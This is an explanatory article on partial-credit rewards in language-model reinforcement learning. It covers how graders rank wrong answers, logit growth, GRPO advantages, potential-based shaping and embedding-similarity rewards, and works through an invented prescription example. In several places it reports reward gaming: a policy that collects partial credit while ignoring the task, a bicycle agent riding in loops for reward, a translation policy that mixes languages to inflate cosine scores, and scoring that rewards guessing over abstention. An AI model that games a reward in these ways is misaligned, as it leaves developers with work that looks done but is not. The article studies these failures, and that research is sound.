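# Whose notion of a near miss should a reward model encode?

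## What is a partial-credit reward, and what does it assume about mistakes?

In language model training, a reward is a number that rates how good an output is. A partial-credit reward can give a wrong or incomplete output a score between the minimum and full credit, much as a teacher gives half marks for sound working with a slip at the end. Any such reward ranks wrong outputs by how close they are to correct. People can disagree about that ranking because they disagree about which mistakes are mild.

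Rewards are part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model acts, receives a score and adjusts. The model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs, so for a given prompt some answers are likely and others are rare. In each round of training, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A grader here is any function that gives an output a numerical reward, whether a formula, a trained model or a rubric (a list of criteria). Many graders compare the output with a reference answer, which the developer treats as correct. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* contrasts this kind of training with memorizing one right answer per example.

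*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of training as the average value of r(x, y)/c minus a penalty. r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, and the constant c sets how strongly the reward counts. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which helps keep the policy's output fluent. A developer's judgment about which answers are better enters this formula only through r.

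Relative scores matter more than absolute ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the advantage of an output, which is its reward minus the average reward the policy currently earns on the prompt. Training broadly makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A wrong output can therefore become more likely if its reward is above that average.

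### Why developers give partial credit

A binary reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. It suits tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the final answer. On hard tasks, however, a policy produces few fully correct outputs early in training. If all its attempts at a prompt fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Such a reward is called sparse, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists sparsity among the drawbacks of scoring only outcomes. *BOW* (2025), a method for training models to reason about the next word of a text, replaces the binary reward with a graded one for this reason. A separate scoring model takes the policy's reasoning as input, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the right word. Two misses that would both get 0 under a binary reward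 can therefore get different rewards.

The gain from partial credit can be large. Clay and colleagues trained a small model on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved the problem in about 4% of attempts before training and about 10% after training with a binary reward. When the reward also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the model solved it in 92% of attempts. The researchers built that grader around the solution to this one problem, so the result shows what an accurate graded reward can do under ideal conditions.

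A partial-credit reward may not need fine gradations. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared a binary reward with a graded one in an experiment with agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Rounding the graded reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 preserved 96% of its advantage over the binary reward. Even with only three levels, someone still has to decide which failures deserve 0.5.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses a reference solution to each task to give credit for partial progress. Some earlier methods instead estimate how likely an unfinished attempt is to reach the answer. Both approaches measure how close an attempt is to success.

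Developers also want graded rewards for open-ended tasks, because a good essay or web page has no exact match to check against. For open-ended text, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses a language model to extract checkable points of content and style from a reference response, and simple rules then check the output for those points. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write small web applications. An application gets 0 if its format is invalid or its source code is faulty, 0.1 if it fails when run, and 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P) if it runs successfully, where P is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements. Each penalty is a severity weight that depends on how important the function is and how badly the application violates the requirement.

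Commercial documentation has recommended the same approach. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to its scoring tools, advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". In one of its examples, a model must extract a person's name and email address from a text. The grader tolerates small misspellings in the name, demands an exact match for the email address, and averages the two scores. That is sensible if the developer wants to send messages. A person whose name the system keeps misspelling might have set the tolerance differently. (OpenAI is retiring these tools. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for graders in evaluation work, and a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives January 6, 2027 as the last day for new fine-tuning jobs.)

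Partial credit also has risks in training. A policy can stall on half-right outputs, as Shang and colleagues show, or collect partial credit while ignoring the task, as happened in *Agnostics* (2025). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that detailed rewards speed up learning but may miss an output's overall quality. Some developers therefore combine graded and binary rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent, combines a graded rubric score with a binary check in a ratio of 9 to 1.

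### One prescription, three wrong answers

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of grader. Suppose that a patient asks how to take a medicine, and that the reference answer is "take one 5 mg tablet once daily". The policy produces three outputs, none of which matches it:

| Output | Binary reward | Share of the reference's seven words | Total daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "take one 50 mg tablet once daily" | 0 | 6/7 | 50 mg |
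| B: "take half a 5 mg tablet twice daily" | 0 | 5/7 | 5 mg |
| C: "ask a pharmacist before taking it" | 0 | 0 | none stated |

Word overlap ranks A first, although A is a tenfold overdose. Scoring by total daily dose puts B first, since two halves of a 5 mg tablet make 5 mg. Output C states no dose, so a developer who scores by dose needs another rule to rank it. A cautious reader may put C above A because a trip to the pharmacist takes an hour, while an overdose may do far more harm.

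A near miss is a wrong output that a given grader scores close to a correct one, so what counts as a near miss always depends on the grader. A grader's near-miss scale is the order and spacing it puts on wrong outputs. Output A, for example, is a near miss if the grader measures word overlap but far from correct if it compares daily doses.

The scale matters because an output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. If these three outputs are the policy's only attempts, their average word-overlap reward is 11/21, or about 0.52. Output A then has an advantage of +0.33, B of +0.19 and C of −0.52. The update pushes the policy toward the overdose in A more than toward B, and away from C's advice to ask a pharmacist, even though the grader scored none of the three as correct.

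A binary reward still ranks mistakes, because giving them equal scores implies that they are equally bad. It gives A, B and C the same 0, so a tenfold overdose counts as no worse than an unusual schedule or a referral, and few patients would agree with that.

The binary reward also requires someone to draw a line between correct and incorrect. OpenAI's guide warns that an exact-match check fails the answer "1" when the reference is "1.0". Output B is a less trivial example. A reader who cares only about the daily total could count it as correct, but a pharmacist would object if the tablet were a slow-release one that patients must not split.

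Output C exposes a further assumption, about how to score an admission of uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that binary scoring usually gives an abstention the same 0 as a wrong answer. Guessing is then always the better strategy, because a guess has some chance of earning a point. Their subject is the scoring of tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward. If an abstention instead earns a credit of t, between 0 and 1, guessing scores better on average only when the guess is more than t likely to be correct. Leaving abstentions at 0 and deducting L points for each error creates the same incentive when t = L/(1 + L), so a credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points. If a patient wants a dose from the model only when it is at least 99% likely to be right, the matching penalty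 is 99 points.

Changing which answers earn full reward can change how a model behaves. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) kept a reward with only two values but gave the full 1 to answers that openly expressed uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

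### Likeness, harm and effort to correct

The disagreement over the tablets is partly about facts but mostly about what the scale should measure. It could measure at least three things: how closely the output matches the reference answer, how much harm it would cause if someone acted on it, or how much effort it would take to correct.

Likeness is the easiest to compute, since it needs only the two texts, but it can score a wrong output too high and a correct one too low. Output A, an overdose, differs from the reference by one inserted zero. A correct paraphrase, "one 5 mg pill each day", shares only three of the reference's seven words and scores half as much as the overdose. Clay and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they trained models to reproduce a film quotation, with a reward based on edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another).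 The reward helped a model that almost never produced the quotation at the start. But a model that already produced it fairly often ended with fewer exact matches than under a binary reward, probably because close approximations earned nearly as much reward as exact matches.

The harm a mistake does depends on facts outside the text. You can't tell from the wording of output A whether 50 mg is dangerous, because that depends on the drug and the patient. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented capacity limit for an elevator does more damage than an invented expansion of an acronym. The direction of the error also matters, since overstating the elevator's capacity is worse than understating it by the same amount.

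The effort needed to correct a mistake matters most when somebody checks the output before anyone uses it. By this measure, A is mild if the checker notices the extra zero, because the fix is to delete one character. C is severe because the checker has to write the whole answer. The web-application reward of Jin and colleagues doesn't follow this measure. It gives 0.1 to an application that crashes because of one misnamed variable and slightly over 0.2 to one that runs but meets almost none of the requirements, although a programmer who had to finish the job might well prefer the one that crashes.

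Stakeholders, meaning the people and groups that the model's mistakes affect, find different measures natural depending on their position. Users who act on an answer directly have reason to care most about harm. An expert who reviews drafts may care more about how much work it takes to correct them, and may fear a subtle error more than an obvious one. False statements that a user would never notice can harm the people the model writes about. The developer pays for the grading, and may also worry that a model which keeps sending people to a pharmacist will seem useless. Members of the same group can also differ. For example, a patient who cannot easily reach a pharmacist may value output C less than one who lives next door to a pharmacy.

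Three kinds of grader turn such priorities into numbers, deliberately or by accident. Embedding similarity converts the output and the reference answer into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and scores their closeness, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A learned metric is a model trained to predict the ratings or preferences of people or of another model. With elicited judgments, developers ask people how alike two answers are, or how many points to deduct for a mistake, and build the score from their replies.

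## How does credit for a wrong answer change what a model learns?

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, but the size of the change also depends on how often the policy already produces that output. A frequent mistake can therefore become more likely much faster than a rare correct answer, even though the correct answer receives a higher reward. Shang and colleagues work out the consequences in a simplified model of training.

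### The logit-growth rule

The model has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers that describes it, and the policy has a parameter vector of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products gives the output's logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

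π(y) = exp(logit of y) / (sum of exp(logit of z) over all outputs z)

Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Suppose that the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all stand at right angles to one another, so that a push on one output leaves the other logits alone. The rule is then short:

growth rate of the logit of y = π(y) × A(y)

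A(y) is the advantage of y, its reward minus the current average reward. The factor π(y) appears because the average weights each output's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. If the outputs' features overlap, every other output z adds a term equal to π(z) × A(z) times the overlap between z and y.

In the tablet example without output B, a policy might start with a probability of 0.01 for the correct answer, 0.30 for A (the tenfold overdose), 0.20 for C (the advice to ask a pharmacist) and 0.49 for worthless outputs that get no reward. Under word overlap, the correct answer gets a reward of 1, A gets 0.86 and C gets 0, so the average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.86 = 0.268. The advantage is therefore 0.732 for the correct answer and 0.592 for A. Multiplying each advantage by the output's probability gives logit growth rates of 0.0073 for the correct answer and 0.1776 for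 A, so A's logit grows about 24 times as fast.

| Output | Starting probability | Growth rate, binary reward | Growth rate if A earns 0.86 | Growth rate if C earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.01 | +0.0099 | +0.0073 | +0.0089 |
| A (overdose) | 0.30 | −0.0030 | +0.1776 | −0.0330 |
| C (referral) | 0.20 | −0.0020 | −0.0536 | +0.0780 |

The last column comes from a grader that gives A nothing and C half marks, so A now falls and C rises. The near-miss scale changes whether the common mistakes rise or fall, but the correct answer earns 1 in all three columns, and its logit grows at a similar, slow pace in each.

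An answer's logit can rise while its probability falls, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the worthless share consists of 49 different outputs at 1% each, the correct answer becomes less likely at first under word overlap, because A's logit rises faster than the correct answer's. As the correct answer becomes less likely, its logit also tends to rise more slowly.

### How a near miss can stall training

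Shang and colleagues prove that this process can delay training for arbitrarily long. Their theorem concerns one best output, one middling output that earns more than the starting average, and a set of bad outputs. They compare training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that gives the middling output the lowest score. For any length of time, there is a starting probability of the best output so small that training on the true reward takes at least that much longer than training on the altered reward to come close to the best result.

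In the proof, the policy goes through two stages. In the first, the middling output is common, so its logit grows fastest and the policy concentrates on it, while the best output loses probability. In the second, nearly every output is the middling one, so its reward almost equals the average, its advantage is close to zero, and the updates become tiny. The best output still has a positive advantage but is too rare for that to matter much. In the tablet example, A's advantage is 0.86 times the combined probability of the zero-reward outputs, minus 0.14 times the probability of the correct answer. A's logit therefore keeps growing until the correct answer is about six times as likely as all the zero-reward outputs together.

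If the best output starts with probability p, the proof shows that training time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) on the true reward and at most as fast as p^(−1) on the altered reward. These exponents are close, so making the best output a hundred times rarer raises the ratio between the two bounds by a factor of only about 1.4. The real times may lie further apart than the bounds, so the proof doesn't show how long the delay is in a typical case.

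A simulation in the same paper has five possible outputs. The best earns 1, the middling one earns 0.8 and the other three earn −1 each. The middling output starts at a probability of 0.5 and the best at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. In the 0.05 case the average reward starts at zero, so the middling output's logit initially grows eight times as fast as the best output's. The policy settled on the middling output and stagnated there. When the researchers cut the middling reward from 0.8 to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The gap between the two reward schemes was widest when the best output had the lowest starting probability. The pattern held when the researchers estimated the updates from sampled outputs, as real training does.

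Shang and colleagues list three simplifications: a linear softmax policy instead of a neural network, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a single prompt. The detailed theorem also requires that the best output start with a probability below about 1.4% and the bad outputs with a combined probability of at most 10%, which leaves nearly 90% for the middling one. The simulation and the tablet example don't meet those conditions, though the simulation stalls anyway.

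The assumption about features matters most for near misses, because a near miss often resembles the correct answer. If the features of the middling and best outputs point in opposing directions, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the best output. If they point in similar directions, credit for the middling output may do no harm, and it may even be necessary when the outputs are extremely similar. Output A differs from the correct answer by one zero, so in a real network, credit for A could well make the correct answer more likely too. But a developer who stopped training halfway would still have a model that recommends 50 mg.

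According to the same analysis, the exact score of some mistakes hardly matters. An output that earns less than the starting average generally loses probability anyway, and an output that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect on the updates. A measure of reward-model accuracy that doesn't penalize misrankings below the average usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though its correlation with them stayed under 0.4. Disagreements about how to rank mistakes therefore matter most for mistakes that the policy makes often and that a grader might score above the policy's average.

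### Half marks for half the task

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The constraints came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with either a partial or a binary reward. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the binary reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

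When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The binary reward taught it both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the rest, it learned neither because it had not produced enough fully correct outputs early on. A developer who can do several training runs might still prefer the binary reward and keep a model that learned both.

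When the model was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both the partial and binary rewards tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, behaved similarly. Partial credit worked better for some pairs of constraints. The model quickly learned both under the partial reward, despite starting out much more likely to meet one than the other, but sometimes failed under the binary reward. Such failures were common when the model almost never met both constraints at the start. For these cases, Shang and colleagues point to earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to a binary reward worked better than using a binary reward throughout.

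The partial reward treated the two constraints as equally important. When a model learned only one, it learned the easier one, though nobody had judged the other less important. Program-writing tasks have a similar problem because the reward is often the share of tests a program passes. *Beyond Binary* (2026) identifies a "cardinality bias" in such rewards that misguides training, and replaces the share with a weighted sum because tests differ in difficulty.

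In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measure how far partial credit departs from all-or-nothing success. In one example, the prompt asks for a list of three bullets that names Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of these three requirements scores 2/3 with partial credit and 0 under strict success. They call the difference, 2/3, the relaxation gap. But partial credit helps when the grader is an unreliable language model, because averaging several small judgments gives a steadier score than one overall verdict.

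Their theorem gives conditions under which the benefit is sure to outweigh the gap. Suppose the grader checks K requirements without error and a response fails at least one. The checklist will give the more accurate update, on average, if the squared relaxation gap plus 1/(4K) is at most the rate at which the overall verdict would wrongly pass a failed response. That rate must be at least 53% for the Paris example and at least 84% for a response that meets nine of ten requirements, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for the nearest misses. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice training on checklists raised scores on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points. The calculation also treats meeting every requirement as the ideal, so a reader who is happy with two out of three would not regard the gap as an error.

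### When every sampled answer is wrong

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper in 2024. GRPO takes the average reward from a group of outputs that the policy has just produced for the same prompt. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the advantage of output i as

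Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group vary.

A policy that gives the correct answer 1% of the time will produce a group of eight without a single correct answer in about 92% of cases. With a binary reward, such a group teaches the policy nothing, because every advantage is 0. Any reward that separates the wrong outputs does produce an update, and since no correct answer is present, the near-miss scale alone sets its direction. Here is a group of four for the tablet prompt:

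| Output in the group | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage if A earns 0.86 | Advantage if C earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (overdose) | 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| A (overdose) | 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| C (referral) | 0 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| Worthless output | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose the developer gives A 0.01 instead of 0.86, only to break ties. In this group the advantages are still +1 and −1, so the push toward the overdose is as strong as before. When a group contains only two levels of reward, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. The gap does matter when the group also includes a correct answer. With one correct answer, one A, one C and one worthless output,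 A has a positive advantage if it earns 0.86 and a negative one if it earns 0.01.

*SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims against sources, replaces a binary reward with a graded one because a binary reward also rewards lucky guesses. The graded reward gives about 0.63 to good reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict and about 0.28 to poor reasoning that ends in the right one. A binary reward would give them 0 and 1. The change makes sense if the aim is a model that checks claims properly, but someone who reads only the verdict might object to a wrong one scoring higher than a right one.

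Another option is to withhold partial credit when it would be the only signal steering the policy. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) scores failed code by its average similarity to the correct code in the same group, up to a ceiling. If the group contains no correct sample, failed attempts get no partial credit. The drawback is that the policy loses the learning signal on the hardest prompts.

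A graded reward can also depend on another model's probabilities. *BOW* rewards the policy with the probability that a scoring model assigns to the correct next word after reading the policy's reasoning. In one example, a dehydrated runner grabs a bottle of something, and the reasoning lists water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution. A LLaMA scorer gave "water" a probability of 0.76 and "juice" 0.0024, while a Qwen scorer gave "water" 0.9995 and "juice" practically nothing. If the original text had continued with "juice", the reasoning would have received very little credit with the LLaMA scorer and almost none with the Qwen scorer. In training, the reward is also 0 whenever the correct word is outside the scorer's top 100.

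Replacing the LLaMA scorer with the Qwen scorer changed the trained models' average result on ten reasoning benchmarks by less than one point. That comparison measured only accuracy, so the two scorers may still lead to different kinds of mistakes. A Qwen policy trained on the graded reward averaged about 69.7, the same as before training, while a version trained on a binary reward fell to about 66.4. The binary version also had to commit to a single word, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. *BOW* argues for graded credit on the grounds that it gives finer feedback, without guaranteeing that it improves training.

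### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra credit can distract a learner from the task. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress toward its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to the form of the extra reward. In their remedy, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of an unfinished attempt, for instance according to its distance from the goal or the subgoals it has reached. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The agent no longer gains by riding in a loop, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

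Extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward except simple rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

This guarantee has a drawback for anyone who wants to grade wrong answers. With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, and for attempts that end, the usual way to secure the guarantee is to set the final potential to zero. The policy's credit might rise to 0.86 as it writes out the overdose, but the last step cancels all of it. Every finished wrong answer gets the same total, so a method that scores whole outputs, like the version of GRPO above, is left with only the binary reward.

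Shaping can still affect the path of learning when the learner receives its reward step by step. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A good potential therefore acts like a good first guess. It affects how the learner behaves during training, but not the final policy if learning runs to completion.

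*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* uses a related design in which a failed attempt keeps its credit. The method extracts a list of intermediate results, or reasoning points, from a reference solution and credits each segment of an attempt for the new points it reaches. This alone could favor an attempt that collects many points but never finishes over one that finds the answer by another route, so the method gives full credit for every point to any attempt that reaches the final answer. Only successful attempts then earn the maximum total, so the best policies are the same as under a binary reward, provided that some policy can reach the answer with probability 1.

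Partial credit helps more on longer tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. The signal-to-noise ratio of the update, roughly its average size relative to its random variation, is proportional to p^(n/2) under a binary reward and to 1/√n under a graded reward equal to the share of points reached. If p is 0.8, going from 10 steps to 40 makes the binary signal about 28 times weaker and the graded one half as strong. On synthetic math problems with 8 steps, the binary reward led to 68% success and point matching by segment to 65%. With 24 steps, the figures were 9% and 19%.

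However, a guarantee about the best policy doesn't determine which mistakes become more likely during training. Word overlap satisfies the guarantee in the tablet example because the correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns less. The scale that gives C half marks satisfies it too. Under both, as under the binary reward, the best policy always gives the correct answer, but from the first update one makes the overdose more likely and the other makes it less likely. If the developer stops after a fixed number of steps, as in the 1,000-step IFBench runs, the mistakes that remain depend on the path training took.

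The guarantee doesn't hold if the policy cannot reach the right answer. Without the correct answer in the tablet example, the best policy under word overlap always prescribes the overdose, while the best policy under the other scale always sends the patient to a pharmacist. The point-matching experiments include a real case, a set of math problems that the starting model never solved within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All of the reward there came from intermediate points, so the best available policy was the one that made the most partial progress. This proved useful when the models had 16,000 tokens at test time, where the model trained with 4,000 tokens did better than one trained with 8,000, which tended to guess early. But the reference solution defines what counts as progress, so an attempt that takes a different route and falls just short of the answer gets credit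 only for the points it shares with that solution.

Even unlimited training with the right answer in reach may not remove the scale's influence. Many developers keep a penalty for drift from the starting policy, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the reward divided by the constant c, as before, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/c). With c = 0.2, the tablet example comes out as follows:

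| Output | Start | Best policy, binary reward | Best policy if A earns 0.86 | Best policy if C earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1% | 60% | 6% | 32% |
| A (overdose) | 30% | 12% | 91% | 6% |
| C (referral) | 20% | 8% | 1% | 52% |
| Worthless outputs | 49% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

A smaller c weakens the penalty and shifts each of these policies toward the correct answer. Some developers drop the penalty entirely, as in the IFBench and *BOW* experiments. The length of training and the range of answers the policy can reach then determine how much of the scale remains.

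## Which mistakes does embedding similarity treat as mild?

The word-overlap score in the tablet example is a simple relative of BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that researchers have used since the early 2000s to compare a machine's translation or summary with a reference text. BLEU measures how much of the output also occurs in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is exp(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the output's.

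ROUGE began as a measure of how much of the reference the output covers. The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall R is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision P is its length divided by the length of the output. The score is usually F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Output A, the tenfold overdose, scores 0.49 on BLEU and 0.86 on ROUGE-L. The correct paraphrase "one 5 mg pill each day" scores 0.46 on ROUGE-L and 0 on BLEU, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers turned to embeddings mainly to raise the scores of correct paraphrases like this one, by giving "pill" credit for being close to "tablet", but this does little to lower the overdose's score.

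### From text to cosine

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that splits a text into tokens, gives each token a vector, and adjusts each vector to the surrounding words. Averaging the token vectors, or keeping the vector of one designated token, produces a single vector for the whole text, usually with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

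cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

Suppose an encoder with two coordinates puts the reference answer at (1, 1), overdose A at (2, 1) and referral C at (1, 3). The cosine similarity between A and the reference is (1×2 + 1×1)/(√2 × √5), or 0.95. For C it is (1×1 + 1×3)/(√2 × √10), or 0.89, so A is the nearer miss. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so moving A to (20, 10) would leave its score at 0.95.

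Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading of students' answers, notes that cosines between text embeddings fall between 0 and 1 in practice. The range is often narrower. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rewards a model for writing explanations that resemble reference explanations. Cosines between explanations were generally so high that the method subtracts a baseline and multiplies the difference by 4, which spreads the rewards over roughly 0 to 1. Without that step, the similarity score would hardly vary, and the other three parts of the reward would determine most comparisons.

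BERTScore keeps the token vectors separate. If the reference has tokens x₁ to x_m and the output has tokens y₁ to y_n, then

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Each token's score is its highest cosine similarity to any token in the other text. If "50" had a cosine of 0.8 with "5" and the other six words of output A matched perfectly, A would score 6.8/7, or 0.97. This is higher than its word-overlap score because the wrong number now adds 0.8 to the total. Soft matching therefore raises the score of the overdose as well as that of the paraphrase.

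In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use BERTScore F1, clipped to between 0 and 1, to reward a model for speaking as a film character, a task with many acceptable lines. They standardize each part of the reward within the group of sampled outputs, so even if the BERTScores in a group differ by only a hundredth, the difference counts as much as a larger one would.

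### A cosine reward for Tibetan

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, made cosine similarity the main reward when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan headlines. They began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference texts token by token, and then switched to GRPO. If s is the cosine between output and reference, the similarity reward is

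0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ represents the minimal quality that the model had already reached after fine-tuning, when its translations had an average cosine of about 0.56. If τ were 0.56, a translation with a cosine of 0.78 would earn a reward of 0.5, while translations at 0.5 and 0.1 would both earn nothing. All mistakes below the threshold thus get the same reward, and the encoder ranks the rest.

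GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling exactly if every output in the group is above the threshold and nothing else in the reward varies. The rescaling matters when the similarity reward is weighed against another term, which here is a check on the script.

The check was necessary because Zhang and colleagues had trained their encoder to place Tibetan and Chinese sentences with the same meaning close together. An output that mixed the two languages could therefore earn a high cosine similarity, and without the check the policy often produced such mixtures. A rule based on character codes gives 1 to an output in a consistent language and 0 to a mixed one. The total reward is 1.5 times the similarity reward plus the result of the check. The paper calls the check a hard constraint, but it is only one term in a sum. A mixed output still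 beats a clean one if its similarity reward is more than two thirds of a point higher, though someone who reads only Tibetan would probably prefer the clean one.

The researchers compared the result with a model that had received supervised fine-tuning on all the data:

| Measure | Translation: fine-tuning | Translation: cosine reward | Headlines: fine-tuning | Headlines: cosine reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
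| BLEU (translation) or ROUGE-L (headlines) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosine with the reference | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Wins according to a language-model judge | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Fine-tuning scored higher than the cosine reward even on cosine similarity, which the reward measured. The judge, GPT-5.2, rated the cosine-reward model higher on headlines, and that model also kept more of its Chinese. But the fine-tuned model trained for three passes over the data at a learning rate 40 times as high, so the cosine-reward model's smaller updates may explain much of the difference in forgetting. No Tibetan readers took part in the evaluation.

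### Credit for new progress only

Similarity can also grade the separate steps of an agent's work, but repetition becomes a problem because an agent that keeps opening the same drawer produces many steps that resemble a useful one. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in a method called SCPO. The method takes the longest successful attempt in a group as the reference and uses a cross-encoder to compare each step of the failed attempts with each step of that reference. Unlike an embedding model, a cross-encoder takes both texts as input together and outputs a single similarity score, M.

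A failed step earns credit only if M exceeds a threshold and the matching point in the reference comes after every point already credited. If the reference opens the drawer once, an agent can earn credit for opening it only once. The credit is (M − λ)/(1 − λ), or 0 if M is below the constant λ. The Tibetan reward uses the same form of rescaling. The credit changes how training treats individual steps, but the attempt still counts as a failure.

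With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, SCPO reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method it builds on. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 74.8% and 65.0%. If every attempt in the group fails, SCPO has no reference to compare them with and gives no credit. It treats a failed step as a near miss when the step resembles part of a successful attempt. That part may be a detour, and using the longest successful attempt as the reference makes this more likely.

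### Where the scale comes from

The developers of an encoder rarely write down which mistakes are mild. The scale follows from the pairs of texts they use for training. In contrastive training, each text a comes with a partner p, and the encoder's parameters change to reduce

loss = −log[ exp(cos(a, p)/T) / Σ exp(cos(a, z)/T) ]

The sum runs over the partner and the other texts z in the same batch, and T is a small constant. The loss falls as the partner moves closer and the other texts move away. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) evaluates 24 encoders, most of them trained contrastively on large amounts of loosely paired text and then fine-tuned on labeled data. One multilingual encoder was instead trained on translations, to place both a sentence and its translation where an English encoder had put the original.

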